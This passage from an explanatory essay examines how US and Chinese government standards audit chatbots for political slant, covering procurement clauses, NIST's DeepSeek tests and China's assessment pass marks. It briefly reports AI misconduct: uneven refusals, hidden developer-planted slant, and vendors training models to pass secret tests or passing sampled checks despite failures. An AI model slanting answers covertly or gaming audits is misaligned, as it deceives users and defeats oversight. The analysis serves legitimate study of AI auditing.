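A closer test would train two models from scratch on corpora that differ only by known removals and rewrites. Liu's classical Chinese models, one trained with later court records and one without, show that this is possible on a small scale. Scoring would have to change, because a slant spread across a corpus can't be described in one sentence and checked against an auditor's guess. The organisers could give auditors both models, ask which one was trained on the edited corpus, and repeat this with many pairs to see whether the auditors beat the 50% expected from guessing.

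## What happens when governments set the standard?

Unlike the organisers of an auditing game, a government that tests a commercial chatbot does not know what slant, if any, the developer planted. It has to decide what counts as a slant and what evidence the developer must hand over. The United States writes these terms into federal contracts when it buys AI models, while China requires developers to meet its own terms before they offer a chatbot to the public.

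### Two principles for federal purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It limits federal agencies to language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

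The truth-seeking principle gives the right result in both of the invented towns. It bars a model from flatly blaming the miners of Tarn Hill, because the evidence there is contradictory, but allows it to blame the miners of Eskmoor. But the order names no reference, so somebody has to decide which real disputes have contradictory evidence, as Tarn Hill's does.

The administration argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn about the world, and that ideology built into a model makes it less accurate. The order applies only to AI models the government buys, and any buyer may specify what it wants. The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" another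 person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The second example is uneven refusal, which auditors can detect with paired prompts. The evidence that most chatbots lean left by default also supports the administration's case, although it does not show that anyone intended this.

### Why intention does not show in the answers

The first example matches a well-known failure of Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The order does not make clear whether a developer has to intend the tuning, as Google did, or the resulting inaccuracy, such as the images of the Founding Fathers, which Google did not intend.

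Even with a clear definition, an auditor who sees only a model's answers can't establish intention. Suppose two developers train identical chatbots without the Tarn Hill coroner's notes. One developer deleted the notes because its owner sides with the regiment. The other's web crawler never reached the archive's site. Because any given answer is equally likely from either model, an auditor who began by thinking there was a 5% chance of deliberate deletion should still think so after a million questions.

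A pattern across many documents is slightly better evidence of political intent. Of 20 comparable documents, ten might embarrass the army and ten the miners, and a model might lack exactly the ten about the army. If ten documents were missing at random, the chance of losing those ten would be about 1 in 185,000. But a developer could produce the same pattern without political intent by licensing a military publisher's archive and no trade union's.

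Read literally, the ban is also harder on developers who correct a political lean than on those who leave it alone. A developer hasn't deliberately encoded a lean that the model picked up from an ordinary corpus, but training it away requires deciding where the middle is, which is a deliberate political judgement.

Most evidence of a developer's intent is in company records, such as instructions to reviewers, filtering rules and emails. A model's output occasionally contains such evidence, as when Grok 4 displayed its searches for Musk's opinions, but a developer who wanted to hide a slant would not let users see this.

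The order also exempts judgements that users can readily see, and it requires the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It therefore comes close to banning only *hidden* slant. xAI's instruction that Grok should assume media viewpoints are biased might be allowed, since xAI published its prompts.

### What agencies ask vendors for

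The budget office's director turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Under the memorandum M-26-04, by Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, an agency must request four things from anyone selling it a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores;
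- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

For riskier uses, the agency may also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, steps that affect factual accuracy, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where feasible, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

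Probably none of the four compulsory items would expose the Tarn Hill answer. A card that summarises a corpus in a few paragraphs won't mention one archive. Users can report only what they notice, and someone who reads that the miners fired first has no reason to complain. Without the weights, an agency also can't use probes or compare internal activity, though it could still try many of the black-box methods.

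The optional test results are more useful, but the vendor chooses the test. GPT-5.5 did far better on Anthropic's pairs than on Phan and colleagues' measure of consistency, and a vendor with two such results could submit only the better one without lying.

The Energy Department went further in May 2026. The contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality mainly by how a model behaves. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for this, with paired prompts where feasible, and check again every year. If the contractor fails to correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment.

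An auditor can test this standard without knowing what anyone intended, which is an improvement. However, the clause sets no pass mark, and "any viewpoint" is far too broad. In the Eskmoor case, an accurate answer disadvantages the view that the soldiers fired first, so the clause's accuracy requirement conflicts with its neutrality requirement. The clause also does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

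The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with a memo by John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied templates for choosing disclosure requirements, requesting documents from vendors and writing the contract. Each part of the department may adapt the contract language to the risk of a purchase. This flexibility is sensible for a tool that summarises maintenance logs, but it means two offices could buy the same model after requiring different evidence from the vendor.

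### A contract clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many other agencies buy. Its clause on language models changed greatly between the first draft and the final version, most of all in the part about ideology.

| Version | What the contractor had to do about ideology |
|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the system followed the two principles, with DEI named as a prohibited dogma |
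| June 2026 draft | Simply "ensure" it. DEI no longer named, but methods of introducing ideology listed, including the selection of training data |
| Final clause, in force from 19 October 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty |

The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares the two drafts and says the June version was stricter only in its provisions on unbiased AI. GSA published that version on 17 June, according to another firm's alert, Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The June version's list of methods came close to prohibiting curated data by name. The list would have helped an auditor very little, because enforcing a ban on slanted data selection requires evidence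 of how the data was selected, and nobody had proposed to collect any.

The civil liberties groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) objected to the principles themselves. They told GSA that terms such as "objectivity" were undefined, that neutrality cannot be technically defined or measured, and that the March draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming one disfavoured viewpoint.

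DEI was removed from the June draft but remains in the executive order, which still binds the agencies. Auditors can measure unequal refusal or effort quite well, but nobody can measure neutrality as a whole with a single score.

Industry groups worried more about liability. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued in July that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to turn into technical measures. It added that companies selling software built on another firm's model can't change how that model behaves (*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment*, 2026). A contractors' coalition wrote that its members cannot "guarantee model neutrality", and Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

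Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, suggested in NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban* that whoever is in power might decide what counts as truthful. EPIC (2026) and its partners warned in August that a government that uses its own benchmarks for undefined principles could pressure developers to follow one administration's politics.

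GSA gave way on much of this in the final clause, which drops most mentions of the principles and the ban on embedding ideological judgements, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government reserves the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. The clause temporarily departs from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

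Tillipman's reaction to the change was "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was less relieved, and told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that the phrase "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people and might become code for content the government dislikes. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles if an agency asks.

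### Should the test be secret?

Under the June draft, the government would not have had to disclose its test data or methods unless it took action against a vendor. BSA objected that nobody can build a product to an unknown specification. That is a fair complaint about the standard, but there is good reason to keep the test questions private, because a vendor who had them could train a model to pass, much as Phan and colleagues did with their small model. An agency could publish its method, its reference and some sample questions, and withhold the other questions.

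The government is also both buyer and judge, which is harder to fix. An auditor who considers failing a true answer as bad as passing a false one should fail an answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be false. But failing a true answer mostly hurts the vendor, who loses the business and may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order if the agency terminates it for cause. If the agency counts only a fifth of that harm, its threshold falls to about 17%, so it would fail some answers that are probably true.

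The final clause also requires a contractor to report within seven days any material change that materially increases a model's bias. The available methods are better suited to this less prominent duty because it only requires comparing two versions of the same model. Bias that was there from the start would not trigger a report.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has also tested foreign models for ideology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

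A ratio of four to one does not show how common the problem is, because rates of 4% and 1% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. The finding is plausible, given how Qwen and other Chinese models handle censored topics. But the reference was an American agency's judgement of which Chinese claims are inaccurate. The test also looks only for Chinese government narratives, so a model that repeated the US government's position on every dispute could get a perfect score.

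The agency's mandate is political as well. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that the tests were part of President Trump's AI Action Plan. The same plan recommended that the institute delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The DeepSeek result could still be right, but a Chinese developer has about as much reason to trust this agency as an American developer would have to trust a Chinese government agency.

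In a later round, NIST published a "CCP alignment score" for several models, including GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. More recent assessments have focused on other risks. In July 2026, CAISI set out to assess the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and did not list political narratives among its aims. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, focused on hacking.

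### China's pass marks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, pornography and false and harmful information. The twelve core values include patriotism, freedom and democracy. Democracy is a contested concept in Gallie's sense, but under the Chinese rules the state decides what it means.

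A service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed criteria in February 2024, in a document called TC260-003. A national standard that builds on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of the core values, and sets these minimum checks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
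|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

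Developers must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They can run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. Officials also put their own questions to models, as the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create 'socialist' AI* (2024).

The last row of the table covers the questions a model should answer, which are about China's political system, history, culture and heroes. A developer therefore can't pass by training a chatbot to avoid politics. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which encourages slanted answers where a refusal would have been easier.

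The data checks are less strict than they seem. A corpus of a billion documents could contain 40 million unacceptable ones and still meet the 96% mark, which may be partly why Casademunt and colleagues could recover censored facts from Chinese models. The answer test also has gaps. If an assessor spread 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32, and a model could fail every question on three of them and still pass.

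Even so, assessors have the methods to apply the standard. They compare answers with a list of prohibited content and don't need to know what the model believes or what its developer intended. If a Chinese-style regulator decided that blaming the soldiers of Tarn Hill damaged the nation's image, the suppressed model would pass and a model that set out all the evidence might fail.

### The state as author of the answer key

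| System | Reference | Who chose it | Main evidence | Can current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and M-26-04 | Accuracy and neutrality, undefined | The White House | Vendors' documents, sometimes their tests | Not for intention |
| Energy Department clause | Equal treatment of viewpoints by default | The department | Yearly tests, including paired prompts | Largely, except where facts favour one side |
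| GSA clause | Whatever the government's tests use | The government | Vendors' efforts and automated tests | Depends on the tests |
| CAISI's narrative tests | CAISI's view of which narratives are false | A US agency | Models' answers | Yes, for known narratives |
| Chinese standard | Core socialist values and a list of risks | The Chinese state | Samples of data and answers | Yes, for conformity |

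In every row, the government that chose the standard also had an interest in the answers. The standards serve very different purposes, since China requires a slant and tests whether the model has it, while the American rules are meant to keep slant out. A company that dislikes the American rules can still sell its model to customers other than the government. China's standard is easier to measure because the state has already supplied the answers it considers right, but that isn't a reason to copy it.

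The Chinese rules give officials more access to evidence about how training data was curated. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets them demand an explanation of the sources, scale and types of a model's training data and the rules for labelling it. The American memorandum mentions steps that affect accuracy, but it does not require a record of what a developer filtered out. GSA's final clause exempts models from some of its rules on foreign control if their weights, code and training data are all public, but public weights alone are not enough.

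Several researchers have proposed auditors who answer to neither the state nor the developer. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew on finance, medicine and environmental regulation to argue that audits achieve little unless the law settles who may audit, what auditors can see and what happens after they report their findings. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith.

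Who pays the auditor can matter as much as access. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally hired its own pollution auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they report that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely record a factory as compliant, and that the factories polluted less.

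Developers could pay into a similar fund for audits of AI models, with no say in who audits them. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where everyone agreed on how to measure smoke. An independent body would need people from opposing sides to approve its references before they knew which models would pass. Even if the sides agreed only that the evidence conflicts about who fired first at Tarn Hill, the auditors could fail a chatbot that blames the miners without expressing any doubt.
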